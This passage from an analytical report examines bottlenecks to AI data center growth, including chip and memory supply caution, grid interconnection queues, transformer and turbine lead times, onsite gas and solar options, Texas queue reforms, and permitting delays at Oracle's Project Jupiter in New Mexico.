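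TSMC is cautious too. In January 2026, when it planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion over the year, Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, Tom's Hardware reported. By July he had raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, but he still didn't take customers' forecasts at face value. He said each customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." This can happen when competitors count the same future sales. If each of three cloud companies expects to win half the market and orders chips to match, their combined orders will be 50% too high.

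Wei said that TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centers to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. This reduces the risk of idle chips like Microsoft's, but it may prolong the effects of slow construction. If TSMC builds fewer plants because data centers are running late, customers will have fewer chips three to five years later, even if there are enough buildings and power by then.

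ASML's record shows how caution can limit the supply of chip-making machines. In 2022, ASML planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It also said it was "preparing for cyclicality". In the third quarter of 2026, it sold EUV machines at a rate of about 68 a year. With the planned capacity, it could have supplied about a third more.

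Long contracts can change whether a new plant is profitable. A hypothetical memory plant costs $20 billion and runs for ten years. Before subtracting that cost, it earns $5 billion a year while memory is scarce and $1 billion a year in a glut. The table shows the plant's total profit or loss, ignoring interest, if the shortage lasts for its first five years and if a glut begins the day it opens. The contracts guarantee $4 billion a year from opening.

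| Terms of sale | Five more years of shortage | Immediate glut |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices only | $10 billion profit | $10 billion loss |
| Three-year contract, then market prices | $7 billion profit | $1 billion loss |
| Five-year contract, then market prices | $5 billion profit | $5 billion profit |

The maker gives up some profit in a boom in exchange for protection against a glut. Contracts that run through 2030 or 2031 would cover about the first three years of a plant that opens in 2028, which in this example removes most of the risk. The guarantee also depends on the customer's ability to pay, and a customer might run out of money in the same downturn that causes the glut. A prepayment is safer because the maker already has the cash.

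Fouquet said that chip makers are expanding faster because their customers have signed more long-term commitments. ASML expects its sales of equipment for memory production to rise by about 75% in 2026, so memory makers' reluctance to expand evidently has limits. ASML now requires large down payments too. However, contracts don't make plants faster to build, and until the new plants open, the contracts mainly determine who gets the existing supply.

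### Whether AI companies can outbid everyone else

AI companies can pay more for memory than most phone makers can, so the shortage might delay phones and laptops while hardly affecting AI. The phone market supports this view. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to memory costs. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025. Shipments of phones under $200 would fall from 533 million to about 180 million. Apple's customers can afford higher prices, and IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027. Counterpoint predicts that the overall market will shrink by 6% that year, compared with IDC's 12.6%, but it also cites competition for memory from servers.

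But if AI already uses half of all memory, taking over other buyers' memory can at most double its supply. AI would need the other half within nine months if its memory use kept pace with the 2.5-fold annual growth in sales of AI computing power. If AI actually uses only a quarter, it would take about 18 months to need the rest. Both figures assume that memory makers stop supplying everyone else, so in practice AI companies would reach the limit sooner. After that, growth would depend on new machines and plants, or on designs that need less memory.

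Price also matters less when suppliers have already promised their output. In early 2026, Cristiano Amon, chief executive of Qualcomm, which makes processors for phones, said the problem was "not just the price" but whether memory was available at all. A small AI company without a supply agreement could have the same problem.

AI companies have even less room to outbid other buyers for packaging. CoWoS lines mainly serve AI and other high-performance chips, so AI companies mostly compete with one another for capacity rather than with phone makers. TSMC also doesn't auction its capacity. Wei said the company doesn't favor some customers over others and wouldn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive that.

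AI chip makers have kept production going through the memory shortage by outbidding phone makers, but high memory prices led some operators to cut back their installations in early 2026.

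## Delays in getting electric power

Even chips that are delivered on time can't be used until a data center has the power to run them. Building a data center usually takes 18 to 36 months, while expanding the grid to supply it often takes 5 to 10 years, according to Song, Kong and colleagues' *From Grid to Chip* (2026). Where the grid has no spare capacity, a site's opening date therefore depends on when it can get power.

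### From application to energization

Large data centers take their electricity from the high-voltage transmission network. A substation with one or more large transformers lowers the voltage before the power reaches the buildings. Getting such a connection involves five steps:

1. **Application.** The developer tells the utility or grid operator where it wants to connect, how many megawatts it needs and when.
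2. **Grid study.** Engineers simulate the network at its busiest hour with the new data center added. They identify the lines and substations that would overload and estimate what the upgrades would cost.
3. **Agreement.** The developer accepts the cost and signs a contract, or withdraws.
4. **Upgrades.** The utility obtains land and permits, orders transformers and other equipment, and builds.
5. **Energization.** The utility and the developer test the connection, and the utility switches on the power.

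The study is strict because it looks at the worst hour of the year. Suppose a substation can carry 500 megawatts. Existing customers use 380 at the peak, and an earlier applicant has reserved 60. Only 60 remain, so a developer asking for 100 has to wait for an upgrade, even if the substation runs at half capacity most of the year. If the earlier applicant withdraws, 120 megawatts become free and the upgrade is unnecessary, but the engineers have to redo the study to find that out. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) counts these repeated studies among the main causes of delay. Many grid operators now study projects in batches, so that a single withdrawal affects the results less.

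The industry calls the time from the first request for electricity to its delivery "time to power". *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives a US average of four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. If those figures are comparable, the wait has grown by an average of more than six months a year. Part of the increase comes from larger projects, because a utility can often supply 20 megawatts from existing lines but rarely a gigawatt. Utilities also have far more applications to study.

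Waits for power differ greatly by place. The table uses Song and colleagues' lead times from planning to connection. Its last column shows how long a finished building would stand without power if its owner began a 30-month construction project when the lead time started.

| Market | Lead time | Wait after a 30-month build |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Tokyo | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| Frankfurt, London, Virginia | 7 years | 4.5 years |
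| Atlanta | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Singapore | 4 years | 1.5 years |
| Sydney | 3 years | 0.5 years |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | none |
| Mumbai | 2 years | none |

Few developers would build that early, so most of the delay comes before construction starts. Some developers can't join a queue because grid operators in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands have paused new applications. The Dallas figure may be out of date, since in August 2026 Texas stopped letting many large data centers connect.

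### Transformers, breakers and turbines

Waiting for equipment can account for most of the delay. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives approximate lead times for the main items. Switchgear includes circuit breakers, which cut the current during a fault.

| Item | Lead time in months |
|---|---|
| Medium-voltage breakers | 4–6 |
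| Batteries with power electronics | 9–15 |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 |
| High-voltage breakers | 12–57 |
| Main substation transformers | 36–52 |
| Complete grid connection | 48–60 |

Other sources agree that the wait for large transformers has grown, but disagree about how long it is now. Lovely gives two to four years, while NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* gives four to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Song and colleagues report that the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that average lead times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. AI is only one of the causes, because electric cars, heating and new factories also need grid equipment.

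Utilities need gas turbines for new power plants, and some developers want them to generate their own electricity. Customers have ordered 110 gigawatts of turbines, but manufacturers can make only 60 to 70, according to figures in the National Law Review, a legal news site. If both numbers are annual, the backlog grows each year by 40 to 50 gigawatts, or about eight months of production. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had 83 gigawatts under contract at the end of 2025, up from 46 a year earlier. Mitsubishi Power is sold out through 2028. The wait for a new turbine is four to seven years, depending on the model, according to Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues' *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026).

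This equipment costs little compared with the data centers that depend on it. Turbine prices have almost tripled since 2019, and the research firm Wood Mackenzie expects them to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. That is $600,000 per megawatt, less than 5% of the $13.3 million per megawatt that the developer Digital Realty spends on a typical US data center.

A missing transformer can be even more costly relative to its price. Suppose 100,000 GPUs that would each rent for $2.40 an hour are waiting for a transformer that costs $10 million (an invented price). The lost rent would be $5.8 million a day, so a two-day delay would cost more than the transformer. It would be worth paying double to get the transformer a week sooner. But when transformer factories are at full capacity, a higher bid mostly moves one customer ahead of another.

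### Empty buildings in Santa Clara

Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a data center in Santa Clara, California. About six years later, the four-story building was still an empty shell waiting for full power, as Gittelsohn and Ma (2025) reported in *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*. Stack Infrastructure, which sought planning approval in 2021, also had an empty building nearby. Each building was designed for 48 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the planned capacity of OpenAI's Abilene site.

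The city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, is spending $450 million on upgrades for these and other customers and expects to finish the work in 2028. In November 2025, Digital Realty said it was working with the utility to get the rest of its power by the end of that year. Six years overstates the wait for electricity alone, because the company also had to get approval and put up the building.

Digital Realty spends 20 to 25% of a project's construction cost on the shell. At its average US cost, 48 megawatts would come to about $640 million, so the empty building would have tied up roughly $130 million to $160 million. The true figure is probably higher because construction costs more in Silicon Valley. But a developer can delay most of its spending, including the cooling and electrical systems, until it has a date for the power. A late connection costs much more once the chips have arrived.

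Data centers in Santa Clara serve local customers who need very fast responses, so their owners can't easily move them to Texas. AI companies have more choice about where to train their models, but they have run into similar problems in other established markets. Dominion Energy, the utility in Northern Virginia, said in 2024 that connection times for large data centers would grow by one to three years, bringing some to seven years. In Oregon, Amazon filed a complaint alleging that a utility had denied it enough power for four data centers. Digital Realty's spokesman said a three-year wait was typical for most of the country, which is a year less than Lovely's average.

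### Why queues overstate demand

In Texas, large customers' pending requests for power grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 a year later, 410 in April 2026 and 474 by August. Data centers account for about 90% of the requests. The record demand on the state's main grid is a little over 90 gigawatts. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reported that forecasts from the grid operator, ERCOT, imply Texas must more than quadruple its energy production within six years, but that ERCOT considers them wrong because of the large number of data center requests.

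Developers have good reasons to request more power than they need. Applications have traditionally cost little, and grid operators have handled them in order of arrival. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt site can apply in four places, adding 2,000 megawatts of requests to the queue, and build wherever approval comes first. Others apply before they have a customer. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, notes that planners can't tell which requests are real. Longer queues also encourage developers to apply earlier and in more places, which lengthens the queues further.

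In June 2026, state regulators approved a new process for studying large requests together, Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero. Its preliminary sorting in September, as given in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, came out as follows:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Gigawatts | Share of gigawatts |
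|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | 204 | 66 | 13% |
| Second tier | 158 | 128 | 26% |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302 | 61% |

ERCOT warned that the numbers would change as developers disputed its decisions, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). An excluded project may still be real, since a serious developer may not be ready yet. Still, the headline queue is a very poor measure of future demand. The first tier alone is more realistic, and it would add more than 70% to the state's record peak if every developer in it built and used the full amount.

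Texas is also making it more expensive to hold a place in the queue. Under Senate Bill 6, a state law passed in 2025, regulators put a draft standard contract for large customers out for comment in November 2026. The draft would require a data center to pay the full cost of its own connection facilities, make nonrefundable contributions toward work on the transmission network, and pay a minimum bill based on the peak demand in its contract. The minimum bill would mean that a developer could no longer cheaply reserve 500 megawatts and use only 100. In some circumstances, ERCOT could give unused capacity to another customer.

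These rules should eventually shorten the wait for serious projects, but screening has also caused delay. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and threatened to deny power to developers that withheld information, Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped approving the energization of data centers of 75 megawatts or more, so even companies with finished buildings and signed customers had to wait along with speculators. By November 28, ERCOT had given no public sign of lifting that pause.

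### Gas power on site

Many developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity, at least at first. Colossus 1 in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. The company planned to keep them as backup after the utility upgraded the connection.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a schedule for doing this at other sites. In the first 24 months, the developer installs small gas turbines and batteries and opens the first buildings. By month 36, it has added the main transformer and high-voltage breakers. The grid connection follows between months 48 and 60, and the developer can then retire some turbines and keep the rest for emergencies. Six small turbines and 20 gas engines would provide about 340 megawatts. If everything arrived on time, the site would open two to three years before its grid connection.

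Gas generators can't easily keep up with the rapid changes in power demand during AI training. Thousands of chips calculate simultaneously, then pause together to exchange data, so a site's demand can jump or drop within milliseconds. Turbines need seconds to adjust. Batteries respond in about a tenth of a second and can absorb much of the difference, and operators can also program the chips to change their power use more gradually. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists these swings among the technical challenges for onsite gas. The agency's satellite tracking also found many onsite gas projects still at an early stage. Announced onsite capacity is therefore no more reliable than the grid queues as a guide to what companies will build.

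The turbine shortage limits how far this approach can spread. Small turbines arrive sooner than the large ones that utilities buy, but a gigawatt site would need about 30 of them, and more for backup. Developers also need permits for the emissions. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, would avoid the wait for turbines. Newkirk and colleagues suggest them for the rare hours when solar panels and batteries fall short, but leave them for future work and give no cost or delivery time.

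### Solar power and the value of an earlier start

Newkirk and colleagues compared grid power, gas turbines with diesel backup, and solar panels with batteries for an AI data center at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Their main example has 100,000 GPUs and a peak load of about 131 megawatts. The off-grid designs had to cover the site's full demand at least 99% of the time. The researchers assumed that solar would take two years to build and gas about four, and that a grid connection would take 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state.

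One kind of solar system converts its electricity to alternating current, which the public grid uses. Another keeps it as direct current, which panels, batteries and chips all use, so it needs less conversion equipment. In a modeled comparison, the direct-current system cost 18% less on average.

Grid electricity was usually the cheapest per kilowatt-hour. Newkirk and colleagues then counted the computing that a company loses while it waits, at $2.40 per GPU per hour:

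adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing) / electricity delivered

The calculation discounts both costs and electricity, so later years count for less. With this adjustment, direct-current solar was the cheapest option at 85% of locations and the grid at the other 15%. Under the assumption that gas plants took only three years, solar's share fell to about 55%, with gas at 35% and the grid at 9%.

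Delaying 100,000 GPUs by a year costs roughly $2.1 billion at $2.40 per GPU-hour. In West Texas, the direct-current solar system delivers electricity at $0.27 per kilowatt-hour. If the grid charges $0.06 and the site draws 100 megawatts on average, solar costs about $180 million a year more. Ignoring interest, the money saved by opening one year earlier would cover that extra cost for more than a decade.

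This method suits a company whose chips are already in storage. A company that can postpone buying chips also postpones paying for them, so it loses only the profit on a year of computing, not the whole rent. In Newkirk and colleagues' sensitivity test, solar and the grid break even at the median location when a GPU-hour is worth $1.61. If the lost profit were only $1 an hour, the grid would beat solar at most locations. But H100 rents had risen above $2.40 an hour by October 2026, and a leading AI company may value its computing at more than the market price.

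The 24-month schedule is also an assumption, based on earlier research and expert opinion. Solar plants of this size need hundreds to thousands of acres, and the researchers assume that developers can get the land without delay. Some of the direct-current safety equipment isn't on the market yet. The researchers estimated grid waits from how long power plants wait to connect, because they had no comparable data for large customers. If solar can be ready in two years, it would be finished at about the same time as the building, and power would no longer delay the opening.

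### Using less power at peak hours

A grid that is full at its busiest hour has spare capacity at other times. In the substation example above, the utility could connect the 100-megawatt data center immediately if the owner agreed to use no more than 60 megawatts during the peak. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), published by Epoch AI, cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by using less power at peak times. That cut equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year, or smaller reductions over more hours.

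*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated a standard test grid with three data centers for every hour of a year. With fixed demand, the grid could support 4,635 megawatts of data centers. Delaying non-urgent work raised this by 21%, and sending requests to a different site raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, without any new power lines. A developer with a single site could use only the first method, and real networks may have less room than the test grid.

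Operators have begun to test data centers that can temporarily cut their power use. Ghosh and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a large cloud facility cut its power use by 25% for three hours and still met its service guarantees. McEntush reports that Texas regulators approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant in May 2026 on the condition that it could reduce its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes. PJM, the largest US grid operator, plans to let some large customers connect before it finishes the upgrades they need.

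Losing 0.25% of a year's computing is minor compared with opening years earlier, so the lost computing is evidently not the main obstacle to flexible demand. Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be cutting their demand on request if it were easy, and that the technical problems are significant. Grid operators also need to trust that a data center will make the cuts when asked. A flexible site still needs a line, a substation and a transformer, so flexibility removes the wait for extra grid capacity but not the wait for the connection itself.

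### Building where power is available

Data is much easier to move than electricity. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much companies could gain by building data centers where there is spare power and serving distant users over fiber-optic cables. They combined data on 12,445 existing data center clusters with maps of power lines, gas pipelines, water, land and fiber. They then used a model to find the cheapest sites for the capacity needed by 2030 while keeping delayed capacity as low as possible. They repeated this for 36 scenarios of data center growth and climate policy.

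If each region relied on expanding its own power supply, 10 to 15% of the world's data center capacity would still face connection delays in 2030. Building elsewhere would allow more than 95% of that delayed capacity to open. Nearly 90% of the relocated capacity would come from the United States and Europe. Canada would receive 47% of it in the slow-growth scenario but 29% in the fast-growth scenario, because its best sites would fill up.

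The delay implied by a 10 to 15% shortfall depends on how fast capacity is growing. Electricity use by all data centers rose 17% in 2025, according to the IEA, and at that rate the shortfall equals about 8 to 12 months of growth. If the power capacity of AI data centers grows 1.75-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate for the AI industry, the same percentage equals only two to three and a half months. Qu and colleagues modeled all data centers together, so the percentage shortfall for AI data centers could be higher or lower.

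The results depend little on how quickly users need a response. The model requires most services to respond within 100 milliseconds and keeps 5% of computing close to its users. Halving the time limit raised the still-delayed share of capacity by only about 3%. Climate policy mattered much more, because grids with a lot of wind and solar power need more transmission lines.

Still, recovering 95% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The model picks sites as if one planner were minimizing costs for the whole world, while real companies compete for the same locations and governments restrict where advanced chips can go. Qu and colleagues also set no limit on the fiber network's capacity. A developer that gives up on Virginia in 2027 and starts again in Canada needs another 18 to 36 months to build.

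### Whether power will stop US growth

Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky answers "Probably" when asked whether US electricity production will keep up with data centers. American power generation has been flat for decades, but demand has been flat too, so the slow growth is weak evidence of how much the country could build. Energy is also cheap compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably pay for power. They can buy gas turbines or solar panels, make their demand flexible, or spread a training run across several sites.

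AI companies can pay more than four times the grid price for electricity and still spend far less on it than on chips. In Newkirk and colleagues' example, each GPU rents for $2.40 an hour and needs about one kilowatt, including cooling. Grid electricity at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour costs 6 cents an hour, or 2.5% of the rent. Solar power at $0.27 per kilowatt-hour would raise that share to 11%.

Past growth also supports Epoch AI's view. *AI energy use* reports that the world's AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and the capacity of the largest single site has kept rising. Capacity grew while waits for grid connections were getting longer, so companies must have planned further ahead or found other sources of power.

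Others are less optimistic about the next few years. McKinsey's *Powering AI* says the United States will probably face a short-term power shortage. In 2025, Anthropic expected the US AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and warned that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for it, though the company had an interest in persuading the government to speed up construction. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, which it attributes to a shortage of power equipment. Some of those plans may have been speculative, like many of the requests in Texas.

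The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ostrovsky accepts that grid connections have held AI companies back, and Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers. A country can have plenty of power overall while particular sites wait years for it. Growth depends on whether companies can keep finding ways around grid delays as they need more power.

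Getting enough power will probably become harder. In late 2025, Epoch AI called the 20 to 30 gigawatts that US AI data centers would need by late 2027 manageable, since 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generating capacity. Ostrovsky expects demand to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if growth continues, or about 17% of that capacity. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued construction to use up the easiest options, such as spare grid capacity, rented turbines and retired nuclear plants that owners can restart.

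Power is therefore unlikely to stop the growth of AI computing in the US but could slow it, and the risk is greater toward 2030 than in 2027. Many of the sites opening in 2027 secured their electricity years ago. A developer that applies for a US grid connection today will, on average, receive power around the end of 2030.

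## Delays from permits and local opposition

A developer that generates its own power can avoid the grid queue but usually needs more permits. Gas generators need an air permit, and a site without a gas supply needs a pipeline, which requires separate approvals. Opponents can contest each of these, so the developer may still face a long wait.

### Approvals and who grants them

A US data center needs approval from several authorities. The table lists the main approvals, though few projects need all of them. Most of the federal time limits come from National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), which covers a law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The air permit times are targets New Mexico's environment department set for one large project. FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

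| Approval | Who grants it | When a project needs it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | The land isn't zoned for a data center | Varies, rarely public |
| Air permit | Usually a state agency | Turbines, engines or fuel cells on site | 3 months from a complete application, 6 with a hearing |
| Water permit | Army Corps of Engineers, after the state certifies water quality | Construction fills in streams or wetlands | Up to 12 months for the state's part, 9 for many pipelines |
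| Pipeline certificate | FERC | A new interstate gas pipeline | A few months if expedited, otherwise much longer |
| Right-of-way | The landowner, including state and federal agencies | A pipeline or power line crosses the land | About a year for federal land |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency in charge | A major federal decision, such as a permit or the use of federal land | Up to 1 year for an assessment, 2 for a full impact statement |

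Federal agencies must complete a project's environmental review before making other decisions about it, though the review itself doesn't approve or reject the project. After the review, agencies generally have 90 to 120 days to decide on the remaining permits. A project that needs a full impact statement could therefore wait about 28 months even if every agency met its deadline. A data center on private land that needs no federal permit avoids this review.

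A developer can apply for most other approvals, such as zoning, air and water permits, at the same time, and can often put up the buildings before the power plant has its air permit. But an air permit covers particular equipment, so a developer that changes its generators has to revise the application or start again.

A project that needs several approvals is likely to be delayed even if each approval usually arrives on time. If a project needs five approvals and each has an 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. This assumes that the delays are independent. If one opposition group contests all five, the delays will tend to occur together, so the chance of having none is somewhat higher, provided each approval still has an 80% chance of arriving on time.

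### Project Jupiter's gas plants

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, near the Mexican border. The 1,400-acre campus is a $165 billion project, according to KUNC's *Oracle revises plans for massive Project Jupiter data center to reduce emissions* (2026). The original plan was to power the whole campus with two on-site gas plants, East and West.

A plant that can emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year, a pollutant that contributes to smog, counts as a major source and faces a stricter review. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article for SemiAnalysis, give the figures from the state's letters to the developer:

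| Plant | Possible emissions (tons a year) | Limit requested | Margin below 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 521 | 248.90 | 1.10 |
| West | 388 | 249.97 | 0.03 |
| Both | 909 | 498.87 | none |

Counted as a single plant, the project would have been well above the threshold for a major source. In December 2025, the state's environment department found both limits too close to that threshold to enforce. It accepted the applications as complete in January and aimed to decide by April 22. In March it moved that date to July 21 and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plans to amend its applications. The developer also hadn't secured its turbines. The West application listed 34, from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase".

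On April 27, Oracle withdrew both applications and replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Oracle (2026) put the reduction at 92%, which is consistent with a comparison against the emission limits it had requested for the turbines. The new plan combined the two plants into one with up to 2.45 gigawatts of capacity.

### The pipeline

Fuel cells still needed gas, and the site had no pipeline. In January, the pipeline company Transwestern asked FERC for expedited approval of a 17-mile line. It wanted to start construction on April 15 and finish by August, according to KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026).

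Two problems stopped this. In March, the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. On April 13, FERC staff protested because the application lacked confirmation from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would not affect historic sites. That office received a request for review only the next day and had until May 14 to respond, but the protest had to be resolved by May 13.

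The deadline passed without the confirmation, and on May 15 FERC opened a full review. It asked Transwestern to study routes that avoid state land, but the company replied that there was no viable alternative.

KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026) reported that the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the 16 miles of the pipeline that cross public land in early May. The agency used emergency procedures to cut its environmental review from a year to 14 days. Construction still could not begin, because the state and FERC had not approved the project.

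Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the site would not get its first power until 2029. Oracle had told investors on June 10 that it would start delivering capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027.

### Developments since June

The state first scheduled the air permit hearing for October 19, then moved it up to September 14. In August, the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the process for almost a month after environmental groups complained about its fairness. A new hearing officer then rescheduled the hearing for December 7, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

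In October, the public learned that updated modeling had doubled the expected concentrations of pollutants. Oracle and the power plant's developer responded with another design, which they said would cut emissions by 35%. The new design was set to become their fourth application in 11 months. A state senator called the development "Project Whack-a-Mole" because its backers answered every objection with a new plan.

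Willis reports in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that in early November the developer gave up its right to an air permit decision by November 23 and joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing, with no new date. According to Ashraf in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, the developer otherwise risked a denial, which could have forced it to start over.

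New Mexico has now refused the pipeline a right-of-way twice, and in August the pipeline company expected a delay to 2027, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026). In October, the state's attorney general told FERC that its environmental assessment was inadequate because it left out the data center's own emissions. A dozen other states urged FERC to hurry. BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects* lists a different pipeline in New Mexico and Texas among the approvals, but not Jupiter's.

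More than 4,000 workers have nearly finished the first buildings, but construction of the power plant had not begun when reporters toured the site in October. Oracle expects to need about 7,000 fuel cells.

Oracle has also proposed a connection to the local utility, El Paso Electric, for late construction work, initial testing and emergency backup. County commissioners are due to vote on it on December 8, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). The connection might let Oracle test some equipment early, but it isn't meant to run the campus.

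Oracle's June forecast of first delivery in the first half of 2027 therefore looks very unlikely to hold. The 2029 estimate is plausible but depends on FERC. If FERC began a full impact statement in January 2027, the review could last until January 2029. If the remaining permits and construction then took four months each, gas would arrive around September 2029. If FERC instead accepts its existing assessment and the state land dispute ends soon, the company could still finish the pipeline in 2027. The air permit might then be the last obstacle.

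The developers caused part of this delay. They submitted plans with almost no margin below the emissions threshold, changed the power source during the state's review, and left the historic review until very late. A more experienced applicant might have avoided some of these problems, though probably not the refusal of state land or the lawsuits.

### The case for review and the case for speed

The review has already reduced the project's planned emissions. Requested emissions of nitrogen oxides fell from about 499 tons a year to 37. The October redesign would cut annual greenhouse gas emissions from about 8.8 million tons to 5.7 million, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Oracle credited the hard technical questions from the state's staff. If the state had decided in the summer, it would have relied on modeling that showed only half the pollution.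 Opponents say that even the new design would emit more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque.

Residents are also worried about water in a region prone to drought. KRWG's *Project Jupiter water information meetings expected in January* (2026) reported that the county's citizens' committee for monitoring the project chose water quantity and water quality as the subjects of its first two information meetings. Oracle says the cooling system recirculates its water and needs only one filling and occasional top-ups.

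Electricity bills are another concern. El Paso Electric said in June that it needed to raise rates partly to serve large new users such as data centers. Oracle denies that Jupiter caused the increase. It has offered customers in New Mexico $540 million in bill credits over 18 years, with $55 million a year for the first three years and $25 million a year for the remaining 15. Some residents saw the offer as an attempt to buy their consent.

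Others object to how officials made their decisions. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center sued the county, alleging that commissioners broke the state's open meetings law when they approved $165 billion in bonds for the project, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). Several public officials had signed nondisclosure agreements.

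The case for building data centers quickly rests largely on the cost of delay. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, estimates that a one-year delay reduces the value of a 100-megawatt US data center by $543 million, or more than 5%. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. The loss from the delay is less than a quarter of one year's revenue at full capacity, because most of the income and costs are only postponed.

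These costs fall mainly on companies and their customers, while neighbors bear most of the local pollution. Reviews can be faster without being less strict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments offer faster reviews to projects that use clean energy or invest in the grid. Developers should be willing to accept demanding conditions in return, because saving a year is worth so much to them.

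### How much capacity opposition blocks

The number of protests and bans is a poor guide to how much computing capacity they prevent. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills for a moratorium, a temporary freeze on construction permits. At least four Indiana counties had enacted moratoriums, but Knuhtsen and colleagues note that these counties had no data centers and, at most, early-stage proposals. Maine nearly adopted the first statewide ban before its governor vetoed it, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of data center capacity there.

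They make a similar argument about withdrawn projects. Developers have pulled proposals in more than 20 states, and local governments in Georgia have rejected rezoning requests. Almost none of these projects had equipment on order or an agreement for a grid connection. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased data centers changed by less than 5%.

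This is good evidence that opposition has had little effect on capacity due in 2026, but much weaker evidence about later years. According to the same article, more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center. Land that a county refuses to rezone in 2026 might otherwise have held working chips in 2029 or 2030. Developers can often move to another site, since they have proposed far more projects than they will build. Opposition would slow the industry only if suitable places with willing governments became scarce.

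The elections of November 3, 2026, suggest that willing places may become harder to find. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and nearly all the results went against the industry. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict construction in different ways, so counting them doesn't show how many megawatts are at stake. Opponents also probably concentrated on places where they expected to win. Even so, SemiAnalysis published its article five months before the elections, so its estimates could not reflect the results.

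Jupiter shows that opposition can also delay a well-funded project after construction begins. SemiAnalysis considers such cases rare. They could become more common if grid delays lead more large sites to use onsite gas power, because each of those sites needs an air permit and some need a pipeline.

### Efforts to speed up permits

The Bureau of Land Management's 14-day review used emergency procedures that the Interior Department adopted in 2025. But rushing a review can also cause delay. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* reports that when the administration tried to fast-track a data center on public land in Nevada, a judge stopped the project until the government followed the required process. NRDC is an environmental group that opposed the new permitting law.

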